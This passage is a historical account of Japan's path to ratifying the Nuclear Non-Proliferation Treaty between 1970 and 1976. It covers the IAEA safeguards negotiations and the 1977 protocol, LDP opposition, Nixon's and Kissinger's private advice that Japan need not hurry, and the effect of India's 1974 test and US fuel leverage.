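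The parties signed this agreement in Brussels on 5 April 1973, according to the original text in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark* (1973). The Japanese Foreign Ministry's 1975 paper gives the date as April 1973 in one passage but mistakenly as April 1974 in another. The agreement, which gave Japan's negotiators a written standard to aim for, follows the model closely but adds a 25-article protocol on how the IAEA and Euratom would share the work.

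### Why Japan called the talks "preliminary"

Japan began exploratory talks with the IAEA in June 1972, while the Europeans were finishing theirs. It insisted that these talks were "preliminary" so that they would not start the eighteen-month limit in Article III. If they had counted, the limit would have expired in December 1973, well before the government sent the treaty to the Diet. The limit could not bind Japan before it ratified the treaty, but after ratification other parties could have argued that its safeguards agreement was already overdue. The Japanese Foreign Ministry recorded that the IAEA had approved the arrangement and clearly understood that these were not negotiations under Article III.

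The label also preserved the government's freedom to decide whether to ratify. The ministry wrote that Japan would not ratify automatically, even if the talks in Vienna confirmed equal treatment. The government would first make a broader political judgement that considered disarmament and the security of states without nuclear weapons.

The fourth round of talks, in November 1973, produced the agreement in principle. The IAEA would inspect Japan with the same methods and workload as Euratom, provided that Japan brought its own system up to the same technical standard. This was the main concession on safeguards that Japan obtained before it ratified the treaty, which it did two years and seven months later.

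If Japan was waiting mainly for equal inspections, the benefits explanation does not easily account for that interval, because Japan had a promise of them by the end of 1973. One possible reason for the delay is that the promise was conditional and Japan still had to meet the condition. In January 1975 the Foreign Ministry wrote that the government was preparing for further talks with the IAEA and would resume them once it was ready. These preparations may explain some of the delay, but not all of it, because the government sent the treaty to the Diet in April 1975, before it had finished building its inspection system, and the Diet took another thirteen months to approve it.

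In January 1975 the Foreign Ministry described a plan to settle the main terms in Vienna first and then seek the Diet's approval. Eklund wrote to the Japanese diplomat Naraichi Fujiyama on 19 March, and the ministry filed the correspondence with its papers on the preliminary talks. The Cabinet submitted the treaty to the Diet in late April, five weeks after Eklund's letter. If the government kept to its plan, it must have believed by then that it had the confirmation it wanted.

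### Ratifying before the agreement was signed

Japan ratified the NPT on 8 June 1976 without a signed safeguards agreement. West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries had been more cautious, ratifying in May 1975, two years after signing theirs. Japan had an agreement in principle and the results of its preliminary talks, but the IAEA had not yet formally committed to any text.

Once it ratified, Japan could no longer threaten to stay out of the treaty, and it came under the eighteen-month deadline. The IAEA could in theory then have offered less than it had promised in 1973, but the risk was small. The Euratom agreement was public, so Japan could easily have shown that it was getting worse terms than Euratom, and it had a seat on the Board that would have to approve its agreement. Still, Japan joined the treaty before it had secured its safeguards agreement, relying on the IAEA to keep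 a credible promise.

Euratom's agreement entered into force on 21 February 1977, nearly four years after it was signed, according to the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Belgium, Denmark*. Eklund and the Japanese representative Yasue Katori signed Japan's agreement in Vienna on 4 March. Japan had bargained for years for equality with the Euratom system, which was still hardly in operation when Japan signed. Japan's agreement entered into force on 2 December.

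### What the 1977 agreement gave Japan

The main agreement, published in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 4 March 1977 Between Japan* (1978), largely repeats the model agreement. Most of what Japan had negotiated for is in an attached protocol of 18 articles, which has the same legal force.

The parity clause in Article 2 of the protocol, which is also available in JAEA's *Agreement Between the Government of Japan and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, requires the IAEA to give Japan treatment "not less favourable" than it gives any other state or group of states. The words "group of states" point to Euratom, although the protocol does not name it. If the IAEA later granted Euratom easier terms, Japan could ask for them as well. Euratom's own agreement contains no such promise, so in this respect Japan obtained more than the Europeans.

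The promise holds only if Japan's national system reaches and keeps the same level of "functional independence" and technical effectiveness as the system with which Japan compares itself. Functional independence means that the people who check a plant do not take orders from the people who run it. Euratom could show this easily because it was separate from both the companies and the national governments. Japan's inspectors, however, worked for the government, and a state corporation owned the country's first reprocessing plant.

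The protocol does not specify who decides whether the two systems are equivalent. Japan could take a disagreement to the joint committee created by Article 18, where Japanese and IAEA officials meet periodically to discuss inspections and new techniques. It could also ask the Board to consider it. If that failed, the main agreement allowed either side to take most disputes to three arbitrators, whose decision would be binding. Japan therefore had a legal right to parity that it could try to enforce, as long as it met the condition.

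Articles 12 and 13 govern day-to-day inspections. Japan and the IAEA agree on an estimate of how much inspection the IAEA needs to do at each plant, and Article 12 makes that estimate the maximum in normal conditions. Under Article 13, Japanese and IAEA inspectors work at the same time. The IAEA's inspectors must observe the Japanese inspectors' work wherever this is enough to achieve the IAEA's purpose. They may carry out other checks if the detailed arrangements for the plant provide for them, or to meet an unforeseen need that is essential and urgent.

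| | Model agreement, open to every state | Euratom, 1973 | Japan, 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise of equal treatment | None | None | Yes, if the national system is as good |
| Other inspectorate | None required | Euratom | Japanese government |
| Joint inspections | State officials may accompany the IAEA | IAEA attends some Euratom inspections | IAEA and Japan inspect at the same time |
| Main method of IAEA inspectors | Their own checks | Observing Euratom where that is enough | Observing Japan where that is enough |
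| Limit on routine inspections | General ceiling | Agreed estimate for each plant | Agreed estimate for each plant |
| Condition on the other inspectorate's work | None | Euratom carries out its share | Japan carries out its share and achieves its technical objective |
| Standing committee | None | Meets at least once a year | Meets "periodically" |
| Who decides that material is no longer usable, so that safeguards on it end | IAEA | IAEA and Euratom together | IAEA |

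Much of the wording of Japan's protocol is identical to Euratom's, and the differences are small. But the IAEA did not trust the two systems equally. To keep the limit on IAEA inspections, Euratom had to carry out its share of the work, while Japan had to do this and also achieve an agreed technical result. Unlike Japan, Euratom also had a say in when safeguards on used-up material should end. The parity clause gave Japan grounds to challenge these differences later.

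The IAEA also kept its independence in both cases. It must verify the other inspectorate's findings through its own measurements and observations, and it may carry out some routine inspections without notice. If it cannot verify that a state has diverted no material to weapons, its Board can report this to the United Nations Security Council.

### How the limits work at a plutonium plant

The main agreement sets a general ceiling on routine inspections. Under Article 80, the ceiling for a plant that handles plutonium is:

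maximum man-days of inspection per year = 30 × √E

E is the amount of nuclear material the plant holds or the amount that passes through it in a year, whichever is greater, measured in "effective kilograms". For plutonium, an effective kilogram is the same as an ordinary kilogram. A man-day is a day in which one inspector has access to the plant for up to eight hours, and 300 man-days make a man-year. The ceiling for a plant of this kind is at least 1.5 man-years, or 450 man-days, even if the formula gives a lower figure.

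For a hypothetical plant that processes 900 kilograms of plutonium a year and holds less than that at any one time, the ceiling is 30 × √900 = 900 man-days a year, or three man-years. That is enough to keep one inspector in the plant around the clock, in three eight-hour shifts, for 300 days a year. The IAEA's safeguards glossary notes that at plants with large amounts of plutonium, the permitted effort may in practice allow continuous inspection.

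The ceiling rises more slowly than a plant's throughput. A plant with four times the throughput, 3,600 kilograms, would have a ceiling of 1,800 man-days, only twice as high. Large plants therefore face less inspection per kilogram handled.

Such a high ceiling makes sense because small errors matter in a plutonium plant. The difference between the recorded amount of material and the amount inspectors find is called "material unaccounted for". At the imaginary plant, a measurement error of 1 per cent of annual throughput would be 9 kilograms, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb. The agency could not accept the operator's or the Japanese government's figures without testing their accuracy.

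Japan's inspection ceiling uses the same formula as the model agreement, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). Japan's advantage came from the agreed estimate. If the two sides calculate that the IAEA needs only 600 man-days a year at the imaginary plant because Japanese inspectors do much of the checking, 600 replaces 900 as the working limit under Article 12 of the protocol. The IAEA would then send the equivalent of two full-time inspectors where it could otherwise have sent three. The 600 figure is invented because the real estimates are in confidential documents for each plant.

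Joint inspections could save the operator more than the lower limit does. Suppose each inspectorate needs the plant to stop for ten days a year while it checks the stock. The plant would lose twenty days of production if they came separately, but only ten if they came together. The IAEA's inspectors would also spend much of their time watching Japanese inspectors take samples and then testing some of the duplicates, so they would have less reason to disturb the process.

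If Japan's inspectors stopped doing their share, or the government stopped sending the required reports, the limit of 600 would no longer apply and the IAEA could inspect up to the general ceiling of 900. Special inspections do not count toward either limit. The IAEA can seek one, after consulting Japan, if it finds the government's information inadequate.

### What Japan had to build

The protocol turned a general expectation, that the IAEA would inspect less where national controls were good, into agreed numbers and procedures for each plant. It did not exempt Japan from anything the model agreement required. Companies now had a clearer idea of how many inspectors to expect and what they would do, and Japanese politicians had an answer to the charge that the treaty put Japan below West Germany. The 1973 agreement had already provided the substance of that answer, so the answer's political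 value did not depend on the final text.

In return, Japan had to create an inspectorate that could do much of the IAEA's work. The IAEA's model agreement required only a system of accounting and control, but Japan's 1977 agreement also committed it to verifying its nuclear material independently of the plant operators. The government had to collect reports from every plant, keep central accounts, report changes to the IAEA each month and carry out its own inspections.

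The Nuclear Material Control Center, a non-profit foundation that processes safeguards information for the government, says it was created on 15 April 1972 because Japan expected to join the NPT. That was two months before the first talks with the IAEA and four years before ratification. At least some officials were already assuming that Japan would join, although the governing party had not yet agreed to it.

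Japan continued to develop its domestic safeguards system long after ratification. In December 1976 it was still planning a full trial of the system. The centre's laboratory at Tokai, which analyses samples that government inspectors collect from nuclear plants, did not open until February 1979, more than a year after the safeguards agreement took effect. Japan's inspectors carry out essentially the same checks as IAEA inspectors, so a Japanese plant may well see more inspectors than it would under IAEA inspection alone. Japan pays for its own share of the inspections. By 1999 it needed so many experienced inspectors that the Diet changed the law to let the government delegate inspections, and the centre began carrying them out in January 2000.

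## Party opponents and Nixon's private advice delay ratification, 1970 to 1974

Japan's diplomats could negotiate equal inspections with the IAEA in Vienna, but some members of the governing LDP had objections to the treaty that no agreement with the agency would remove. The government would not submit the treaty to the Diet without the party's support. In January 1972, five months before the Vienna talks began, President Nixon also told Prime Minister Satō privately that Japan need not hurry to ratify it.

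### What the opponents objected to

The NPT would hold Japan to a lower status for at least 25 years, however much its economy grew. Satō touched on this when he met Nixon at the president's house in San Clemente, California, on 6 January 1972. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the President's File* for that day, he remarked that all five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council were nuclear powers, but that France and China were still outside the treaty. He asked whether the other three could persuade them to join. Nixon doubted he had that kind of influence with China, and he had not raised the matter with the French president.

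Opponents of the treaty also wanted Japan to remain uncommitted, though for different purposes. Some wanted Japan to be able to build a bomb. The Japan Times, describing diplomatic papers declassified in 2008, reports that the government was anxious not to upset "hawkish elements" in the LDP who advocated nuclear arms. Others wanted Japan to withhold its commitment until the nuclear powers disarmed, which was the government's public reason for waiting. Ambassador Shimoda had argued for this in 1969, but he was a diplomat, not a party politician.

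Members of either camp within the party are hard to identify. *The smiling Buddha effect* (O'Mahoney, 2020), a study of how India's May 1974 nuclear test changed American and Canadian policy, identifies two opponents, both from American papers written after the test. Kinji Moriyama, who ran the Science and Technology Agency, argued that Japan could get nuclear fuel without the treaty. Yasuhiro Nakasone, trade minister in the same Cabinet, cited remarks by Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, as a sign that Washington did not much care whether Japan ratified. Politicians who wanted a bomb and those who wanted a bargaining counter could both have used either argument.

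Those who wanted a bomb had good reason not to say so publicly. In June 1974 the American embassy in Tokyo reported that, according to Yoshiro Kawashima, director of the Nuclear Material Control Center, no Japanese politician or official would have openly advocated keeping the nuclear option two months earlier. If he was right, the hawks who worried the government in 1973 were making their case in private, and some may have used the more respectable argument about disarmament in public.

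Doubts about American protection gave both camps another reason to wait. Schaller's *The Nixon "Shocks" and U.S.-Japan Strategic Relations* traces these doubts to July 1969, when Nixon announced that Asian allies must take main responsibility for their own defence, although he promised that the United States would still resist nuclear intimidation. On 15 July 1971 Nixon announced that he would visit China. Satō had stood by Washington's policy of isolating Peking, which had done him some political harm, but he heard the news only three minutes before the broadcast. A week earlier the American defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had assured him that no basic change was coming. The American ambassador in Tokyo reported that most LDP leaders were "upset as hell", and a tearful Satō told a visiting Australian politician that the Americans had let him down.

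Nixon had reversed his China policy without consulting Japan, and anyone who feared that he might one day reconsider defending Japan would hesitate to sign away its means of self-defence. Satō told Nixon on 6 January that the shock in Asia ran deeper than the president could imagine, but he also said that Japan had no recourse in defence except the American nuclear umbrella. Nixon came closer to the hawks' argument. He described Japan as "naked before the world in terms of its self defense", and said it faced an unacceptable choice between building its own deterrent and coming to terms with its nuclear-armed neighbours. He then assured Satō that his trip to Peking would not weaken American commitments.

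### Nixon's order not to press other countries

Within weeks of taking office, Nixon had decided not to press other countries over the treaty. At a National Security Council meeting on 29 January 1969, Kissinger asked how hard the United States should push them once it had ratified, and added that not pressing the West Germans would help them. According to minutes quoted by O'Mahoney, Nixon wanted "no arm twisting" and said that other states should decide for themselves.

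A week later, Kissinger turned this into an instruction to the government in *National Security Decision Memorandum 6*. The United States would ratify the treaty, but officials were not to pressure other nations to follow, "in particular the Federal Republic of Germany". In public they were to sound optimistic that other countries would sign or ratify, while dissociating themselves from any plan to make those countries do so. Nixon sent the treaty to the Senate the same day, which consented in March by 83 votes to 15.

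The directive ruled out pressure but not encouragement, and State Department officials continued to tell their Japanese counterparts that the United States hoped Japan would ratify. Nixon also ordered his officials to make clear that the treaty neither created new American commitments abroad nor broadened existing ones. Japan therefore could not expect a stronger defence guarantee in return for joining, and while the directive stood, it had little reason to fear that staying out would lose it the guarantee it had.

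Nixon reportedly went further in private. Richard Sneider, a State Department specialist on Japan, later told the journalist Seymour Hersh that at the November 1969 summit, where Nixon agreed to return Okinawa, the president hinted broadly to Satō that the United States would "understand" if Japan decided to acquire nuclear weapons. An American interpreter, the only other American present, was so troubled that he passed his notes to senior colleagues, and career diplomats then told the Japanese that they had misunderstood. Schaller, who recounts the story, thinks that Satō had understood perfectly well and signed the NPT soon afterwards anyway. The account is second-hand and dates from years later. But Morton Halperin, a former member of Kissinger's staff, also remembered Kissinger saying repeatedly that countries such as Israel and Japan would be better off with nuclear weapons.

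### The conversation at San Clemente

A written record exists of Nixon and Satō's talks at San Clemente in January 1972. On the first day, shortly after Satō mentioned that Japan had signed the NPT, Nixon asked him whether it had. Satō replied that only ratification remained, and that Japan was holding it back until it had resolved the inspection problem. He said the difficulty over ratification would disappear if the parties could work out a fair system.

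Satō returned to the subject the next morning, 7 January. The State Department's *Memorandum for the President's File*, drafted by the embassy interpreter James Wickel, records that he asked whether Japan should move rapidly to ratify. Nixon first followed his 1969 directive, saying that each nation should decide according to its own interests and that the United States was not pressing Japan. He then added that Japan "might take its time, and thus keep any potential enemy concerned", and asked Satō to forget the remark.

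Satō asked his ambassador in Washington, Nobuhiko Ushiba, whether inspection was the only thing holding up ratification, and Ushiba said it was. O'Mahoney attributes this statement to Satō, who had said much the same the day before. Nixon agreed that inspection was very important, but soon returned to his own theme that Japan's position would be stronger if possible opponents had cause to worry. He understood that the government had to say at home that it would not develop its military power, but thought it better in foreign policy not to specify what Japan would not do. He recalled President Eisenhower's advice that telling an enemy what you would not do only encouraged him to push you around.

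Satō did not pursue this. He said that anti-war feeling ran deep in Japan, stressed that all Japanese abhorred nuclear weapons, and described visiting the museum in Hiroshima the previous summer. Nixon replied with a hunting story whose moral was that a sitting duck could easily become a Peking duck.

O'Mahoney argues that the exchange "can only be interpreted" as encouragement to let China think that Japan might build a bomb. That is the natural reading of the remark about taking time, because delaying ratification could worry an enemy only by suggesting that Japan might want nuclear weapons. Nixon's later comments, which concerned Japan's military strength in general, are less clear. He did not advise Satō to build a weapon or to reject the treaty permanently.

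On 6 January Satō had suggested that Nixon tell Peking that the United States would not supply Japan with nuclear weapons, so that China need not fear Japanese militarism, but Nixon preferred to keep China uneasy. He was about to visit Peking, where he could present the American presence in Japan as a restraint on a country that might otherwise rearm. Schaller quotes a 1975 deposition in which Nixon described taking a tough line with the Chinese over the defence treaty with Japan. By that account, he and Kissinger had warned Zhou Enlai, China's premier, that they would encourage a Japanese bomb if China refused to co-operate against the Soviet Union on American terms. Such a warning would have been much less credible if Japan had ratified the NPT.

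At the same meeting, Nixon urged Satō to buy an American jet trainer and to find indirect ways of contributing to the cost of American forces in Japan, but he did not ask for ratification.

### Two American policies

The State Department wanted Japan to ratify the treaty but struggled to get the White House to express support for ratification. In April 1972 its officials warned Kissinger that Nixon had left the NPT out of his latest annual report on foreign policy, and that people in Tokyo saw this as a sign of weakening American commitment.

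In June, a week before Kissinger was due in Japan, U. Alexis Johnson, a former ambassador in Tokyo, wrote to him in *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)* that the Japanese government and public both seemed unsure how firmly the United States held to the view that Japan should not acquire nuclear weapons. A senior Soviet official at the IAEA had raised the same question. Johnson asked Kissinger to address these doubts by telling the Japanese that Washington still hoped they would ratify. He also wanted Kissinger to reassure them about the security treaty, because their decision would depend partly on their confidence in the nuclear umbrella. American officials could then tell Moscow that Kissinger had done so.

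Johnson thought it was a good time for Japan to ratify. The United States and the Soviet Union had just concluded the first agreements from SALT, their talks on limiting strategic arms, and he expected these to weaken the complaint that the NPT bound only countries without nuclear weapons. He also argued that Peking would very much welcome Japan's membership, though Nixon had given China's worry as a reason for Japan to wait.

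Kissinger followed Nixon's line. On 13 June, back in Washington, he told Nixon that the State Department had been "bugging the daylights out of" him with briefing papers, letters and planted questions to get him to support the treaty in public. He said he had "mumbled around" whenever the American ambassador was present, but had told Satō and Foreign Minister Takeo Fukuda in private that Nixon's words at San Clemente were American policy.

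Kissinger repeated the message to Satō in Tokyo in February 1973, in another conversation that O'Mahoney quotes. He asked whether Satō remembered the discussion of the NPT at San Clemente. Satō said he recalled it in detail and often thought of it. Kissinger assured him that the policy had not changed and advised him to ignore what anyone else might say. That presumably included the State Department. Only weeks earlier, the department had asked for the next annual report to reaffirm the treaty's high priority to encourage key countries to join, according to its *Documents on Arms Control and Nonproliferation, 1973–1976*.

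Satō was no longer prime minister when Kissinger spoke to him. He had resigned in July 1972, a few weeks after Kissinger's first message, and Kakuei Tanaka had succeeded him. Satō remained influential in the party and could pass the advice on, but he could no longer decide when to send the treaty to the Diet.

### The promise missing from the 1973 joint statement

Tanaka met Nixon in Washington on 31 July and 1 August 1973. While officials were preparing the joint statement, the American side proposed a clause in which Tanaka would tell Nixon that Japan would contribute to disarmament by ratifying the NPT. The Japanese refused. According to an internal paper of 13 August described by The Japan Times, they argued that LDP members were divided and that a promise made in Washington would look like surrender to American pressure, which would make early ratification harder for the government to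 achieve. The Americans accepted the argument and dropped the clause.

The objection made sense, because opponents in the party could attack a treaty that Japan appeared to have accepted on American orders, whatever its merits. But it also suited a government that was in no hurry, since Tokyo could decline to make a commitment while claiming that this would help it keep the commitment. The internal paper does not show which motive was stronger, because it mainly records what the Japanese had told the Americans.

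The proposal must have puzzled any Japanese official who knew of Kissinger's messages, because American negotiators were asking for a public promise that Kissinger had privately told Satō not to worry about. Nixon did not ask for it either when he discussed nuclear capabilities with Tanaka on 31 July. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, he remarked that many foreign leaders already considered Japan a nuclear power, and that an economic giant could not remain a "political pygmy". Tanaka replied twice that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, because its constitution did not allow it. Nixon put hardly any pressure on Tanaka, although the Japanese feared the appearance of American pressure.

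The final text, the *Joint Communique of Japanese Prime Minister Tanaka and U.S. President Nixon* (1973) in "The World and Japan" Database, shows how much Japan could obtain without ratifying. Nixon confirmed that the United States would keep adequate deterrent forces in the region. He said that Japan should have permanent representation on the Security Council, which would have eased one of the inequalities Satō had complained of. Both governments promised their best efforts towards a joint venture to secure enriched uranium. Nixon also said he had authorised American companies to study, with a Japanese partner, an enrichment plant in the United States in which Japan might take part. None of these passages mentions the NPT. Washington's enrichment contracts allowed it to stop deliveries on NPT grounds, but in August 1973 Nixon offered more co-operation on fuel and did not threaten to withdraw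 it.

The statement also casts doubt on Japan's public reason for the delay, that it was holding out for disarmament. Tanaka joined Nixon in expressing satisfaction with the SALT agreements, yet his government would not promise to ratify. A government that sincerely wanted disarmament could still have refused, because the agreements only limited the growth of the two arsenals and dismantled very little. But in 1973 Japanese negotiators talked about their party rather than disarmament. If disarmament had been the main obstacle, they would have had every reason to say so, since they could have asked for more of it without giving anything up.

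### How much each factor delayed ratification

Japan could legally have ratified without a safeguards agreement, as it did in 1976, but in January 1972 it had no draft to rely on. Euratom's negotiators did not settle their text until that July, so Japan could not yet tell what equal treatment would mean. If Japan had ratified in January, it would have given up its main leverage and had to negotiate undefined terms under the eighteen-month deadline. Even Johnson, who wanted ratification more than anyone in the White House did, assumed that Japan would have to settle safeguards before the government asked the Diet to approve the treaty.

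A president who cared about the treaty might have saved some time by urging Satō to start talks with the IAEA sooner. The agency approved its model agreement in 1971, but Japan did not open talks until June 1972. Even with American encouragement, Japan would still have wanted to see Euratom's terms, and after reaching an understanding with the IAEA it would have needed approval from the party and the Diet. Ratification before November 1973 was therefore very unlikely, whatever Nixon had said at San Clemente. His remark also did not stop the preparations, since Japan began its talks in Vienna five months later.

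Inspection explains less of the delay after November 1973. West Germany, a rough comparison, signed its safeguards agreement in April 1973, and according to O'Mahoney its parliament had approved ratification before India's test in May 1974, or within about thirteen months. At that pace, counting from the November 1973 understanding, the Diet would have approved the treaty around the end of 1974, but it did not do so until May 1976. Japan still had to build an inspection system, which accounts for part of the difference, but the split in the LDP now mattered much more than before.

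Nixon's advice also did more harm at this stage because it gave the opponents an argument. In March 1974 the Japanese diplomat Toshio Yamazaki told the Americans that opponents in the Cabinet claimed the United States was "not really enthusiastic any longer about the NPT". O'Mahoney thinks word of the private messages had probably spread among Japan's leaders, but anyone in Tokyo could also have inferred this loss of enthusiasm from the silence in Nixon's annual report, as the State Department had warned two years earlier.

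Better evidence of a leak comes from September 1974, when another Japanese diplomat, Masahiro Nishibori, told American officials of reports that Nixon had advised Satō directly not to ratify and to keep the option of building nuclear weapons. The reports overstated what Nixon had said at San Clemente, but plainly derived from it. Nishibori added that the treaty's opponents in the governing party were few and relied largely on this claim. By then Kissinger had begun to change his mind about the treaty, but no one in Washington had yet told the Japanese to disregard Nixon's advice.

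## India's nuclear test and the threat to Japan's reactor fuel, 1974 to 1976

India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974 and called the explosion peaceful. Its scientists had produced the plutonium in a research reactor supplied by Canada, with heavy water from the United States. India had never signed the NPT, so the test did not violate the treaty. But India had used civil equipment to make a nuclear explosive, and Japanese politicians who disliked the treaty could now argue that the treaty was failing. The test also alarmed officials in Washington, who had not yet withdrawn Nixon's private advice that Japan might take its time over ratification.

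### A setback in Tokyo

If many more states were about to acquire nuclear weapons, ratifying the treaty would bind Japan until at least 1995 while its rivals stayed free to build them. Within days of India's test, Japanese defence and nuclear specialists predicted that it would make Japan more reluctant to ratify, according to American telegrams that O'Mahoney quotes. In June Prime Minister Tanaka said publicly that the government was seriously reconsidering whether to ratify.

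Kawashima, of the Nuclear Material Control Center, told the American embassy that people on the right of the LDP now commonly argued for keeping the option of building nuclear weapons. In July the Foreign Ministry told the embassy that India's test and American offers of nuclear plants and fuel to Egypt and Israel had strengthened the treaty's opponents. Both accounts came from people who wanted Japan to ratify and who stood to gain from worrying the Americans. Tanaka's public remark is better evidence that the test did real damage. Even so, the government did not abandon the treaty. Kissinger's briefing notes for President Ford's visit to Tokyo that November referred to Japan's "announced intention to ratify".

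The test also gave the treaty's supporters a reason to hurry. Some Foreign Ministry officials feared the world might lose its chance to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Early in 1975 Nishibori, then Japan's disarmament ambassador, told an American official that if Japan did not ratify now, it never would.

### The American reversal

Kissinger, by 1974 both secretary of state and national security adviser, at first wanted to do little about India. In a message to his deputy Brent Scowcroft the day after the test, Kissinger (1974) called it "highly unwise" to organise a worldwide reaction. He thought this would antagonise India and barely affect other countries' programmes. But in the same message he asked for a comprehensive review of policy.

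Kissinger's *National Security Study Memorandum 202* (1974) ordered the review on 23 May. Officials had until 12 June to consider, among other things, whether the United States should press more countries to join the treaty, and how hard. Nixon had forbidden such pressure in February 1969.

The work went to the NSC Under Secretaries Committee, a group of senior officials serving the National Security Council. In a June draft they warned that as many as ten more states might acquire some nuclear weapons capability or stage "peaceful" explosions of their own. They did not expect Japan to be one of them soon. Japan and West Germany could build large numbers of weapons, but domestic politics and the American alliance held them back. The officials worried more that if Japan and Italy stayed out of the treaty, other countries would be less likely to join, and even a strong supporter such as Canada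 might lose interest.

The committee recommended telling the Japanese of America's "intense interest" in ratification that year. It also wanted to finish the talks on IAEA inspection of American civil plants by the end of 1974, partly to help Japan's government persuade its critics. But the officials warned that pressure could drive customers to suppliers with looser controls or lead them to build their own plants.

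Kissinger was still unconvinced when he met his advisers on 12 July. The transcript, the Department of State's *The Secretary's Analytic Staff Meeting* (1974), records an official named Pollack asking for a prompt statement of support for the NPT because American silence was affecting the debate in Japan. Kissinger doubted that three weeks would decide the matter there. He wanted a general strategy first, and thought the treaty would look discriminatory without one.

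Winston Lord, the head of policy planning, suggested warning countries that acquiring nuclear weapons would damage their relations with the United States. Kissinger replied that Washington would not abandon an important country merely because it had built a bomb. He did not mention Japan, but his objection applied especially to it. Cutting off Japan's fuel would have endangered America's most important alliance in Asia, when Japan had already signed the treaty and hardly anyone expected it to build a bomb.

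At a second meeting in early August, Kissinger asked how the United States could make other states ratify. Fred Iklé, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said the targets were Japan and Italy, "where they are close to a decision", and mainly Italy. The officials considered making nuclear supplies or technical co-operation "contingent on membership". U. Alexis Johnson said he had heard privately that the treaty's Japanese supporters mainly argued that Japan risked eventually losing American fuel. O'Mahoney dates this meeting to 8 August, but the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) lists a transcript, apparently of the same meeting, dated Friday 2 August.

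In their briefing paper for the meeting, Iklé and Lord had proposed a gentler approach than conditional supply, which was to indicate to Japan that it would enjoy "a more favorable position" in nuclear co-operation as a treaty member. Ingersoll later recommended the same approach to Ford in *Memorandum From the Chairman of the National Security Council Under Secretaries Committee*. He advised sending high-level messages to remove any Japanese doubt about the importance of ratification, and looking for ways to favour treaty members in fuel supply, technology and perhaps credit. He also asked for urgent work to define this preference, so the administration did not yet have a specific reward to offer.

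### The message of February 1975

Supporters of the treaty inside the Japanese government were asking for American encouragement. In September 1974, Nishibori told the Americans he thought a word from Ford to Tanaka in Tokyo, "even in a low-key way", that he hoped Japan would ratify would be the final factor in persuading the prime minister to proceed. Kissinger's notes for the November visit included a friendly line for Ford about Japan's intention to ratify, but Kissinger also advised him against heavy pressure.

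The visit did not settle the matter. On 18 February 1975 Iklé, in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, told Ford that the NPT was "at an impasse" because Japan and Italy might delay indefinitely, which could lead other signatories not to ratify and members to withdraw. He thought the treaty mattered especially for countries like Japan, where the obstacles to building a bomb were more political than technical. Export controls could do little to restrain such a country, he argued, but a treaty commitment might help its leaders resist domestic pressure to build one. Nixon and Kissinger had given the Japanese good reason for what Iklé called their "mistaken impression that we are rather indifferent", and he asked Ford to correct it by telling them plainly that the United States wanted them to ratify.

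On 24 February Deputy Secretary of State Robert Ingersoll formally told the Japanese ambassador, Yasukawa, on Kissinger's behalf that the United States thought Japan should ratify as soon as possible. He said ratification would "strengthen the weight of Japan's voice" in dealing with supplier countries and in civil nuclear co-operation. He was offering influence and goodwill, and O'Mahoney reports no threat about fuel.

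In March 1975, Schlesinger wrote that he would consider "somewhat more forceful means of persuasion" with Japan and Italy than Iklé had proposed (Schlesinger, 1975, *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Schlesinger to Secretary of State Kissinger*). The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed. Schlesinger did not say what means he had in mind.

Miki, who had replaced Tanaka as prime minister in December, announced his intention to ratify a month before Ingersoll's message, so the message cannot explain the Japanese government's decision to proceed. It did help Miki deal with his party, because opponents could no longer claim that Washington preferred delay. O'Mahoney argues that American and Canadian leverage was crucial to the decisions to ratify, but in Japan's case much of that leverage must have come from fears that leaders and companies already had about their fuel.

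### What the fuel contracts allowed

Most of Japan's reactors needed enriched uranium, and Japan had no commercial enrichment plant. In January 1975 the Japanese Foreign Ministry wrote that the United States supplied "the majority" of the country's enriched uranium and would probably continue to do so for some time. An interruption would have threatened Japan's energy plans more than its immediate electricity supply, because nuclear power produced only about a twentieth of its electricity in 1975. After the oil crisis of 1973, Japan was counting on reactors that would need fuel for decades, and power companies could hardly invest in them without a dependable supply.

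Japan had few other places to get its uranium enriched. According to the Under Secretaries Committee, France was the only country selling enrichment services that had not joined the NPT and did not appear to be moving towards joining. Its large Eurodif plant did not start production until 1979. The committee expected America's dominance to decline as other countries built plants, and noted that existing American plants were running out of spare capacity. American companies were considering a new plant, but nobody had yet decided to build it. It would have a capacity of 9 million separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. A large reactor needs roughly 120,000 units a year, so the plant could supply about 75 of them.

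In July Pollack told Kissinger that American control over its reactor customers would last about fifteen years, because for that long they would struggle to find suitable fuel elsewhere or maintain the equipment without help. He was talking about Egypt, and Japan's engineers would probably have needed less help. Fuel gave the United States more leverage over Japan than maintenance did, although that leverage was declining. The committee pointed out that the United States had influence only while it remained an attractive supplier. Threatening a customer as large as Japan would have given others a reason to buy elsewhere.

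Since 1971, American enrichment contracts had included a clause that let Washington end deliveries that conflicted with its NPT obligations. A side letter confirmed the clause for Japan, but it did not make ratification a condition of supply. Article III of the treaty requires safeguards on the material supplied but does not require the customer to be a member. Almost all of Japan's material was already under safeguards, as the Japanese Foreign Ministry itself noted in its August 1974 table of arguments, so the United States could continue to fuel Japanese reactors whether or not Japan ratified.

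The risk was that Washington would one day interpret its duties more strictly, or that the safeguards in the older agreements would lapse. Because the American government could act on its own, Japan might have had to argue its case while deliveries were suspended. By January 1975 the Foreign Ministry was citing the clause to argue that Japan must join the treaty to "eliminate the causes of instability" in its fuel supply. Joining would have reduced the uncertainty, but the ministry exaggerated the legal danger.

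### Reactors for Egypt and Israel

In June 1974, less than a month after India's test, the Nixon administration announced plans to sell power reactors and fuel to Egypt and Israel. Egypt had signed the NPT without ratifying it, and Israel had not signed. Japanese supporters of the treaty had been warning that countries outside it might lose American fuel, but Washington was now offering fuel to two of them. According to Kawashima, Moriyama immediately cited the planned sales to support his argument about fuel.

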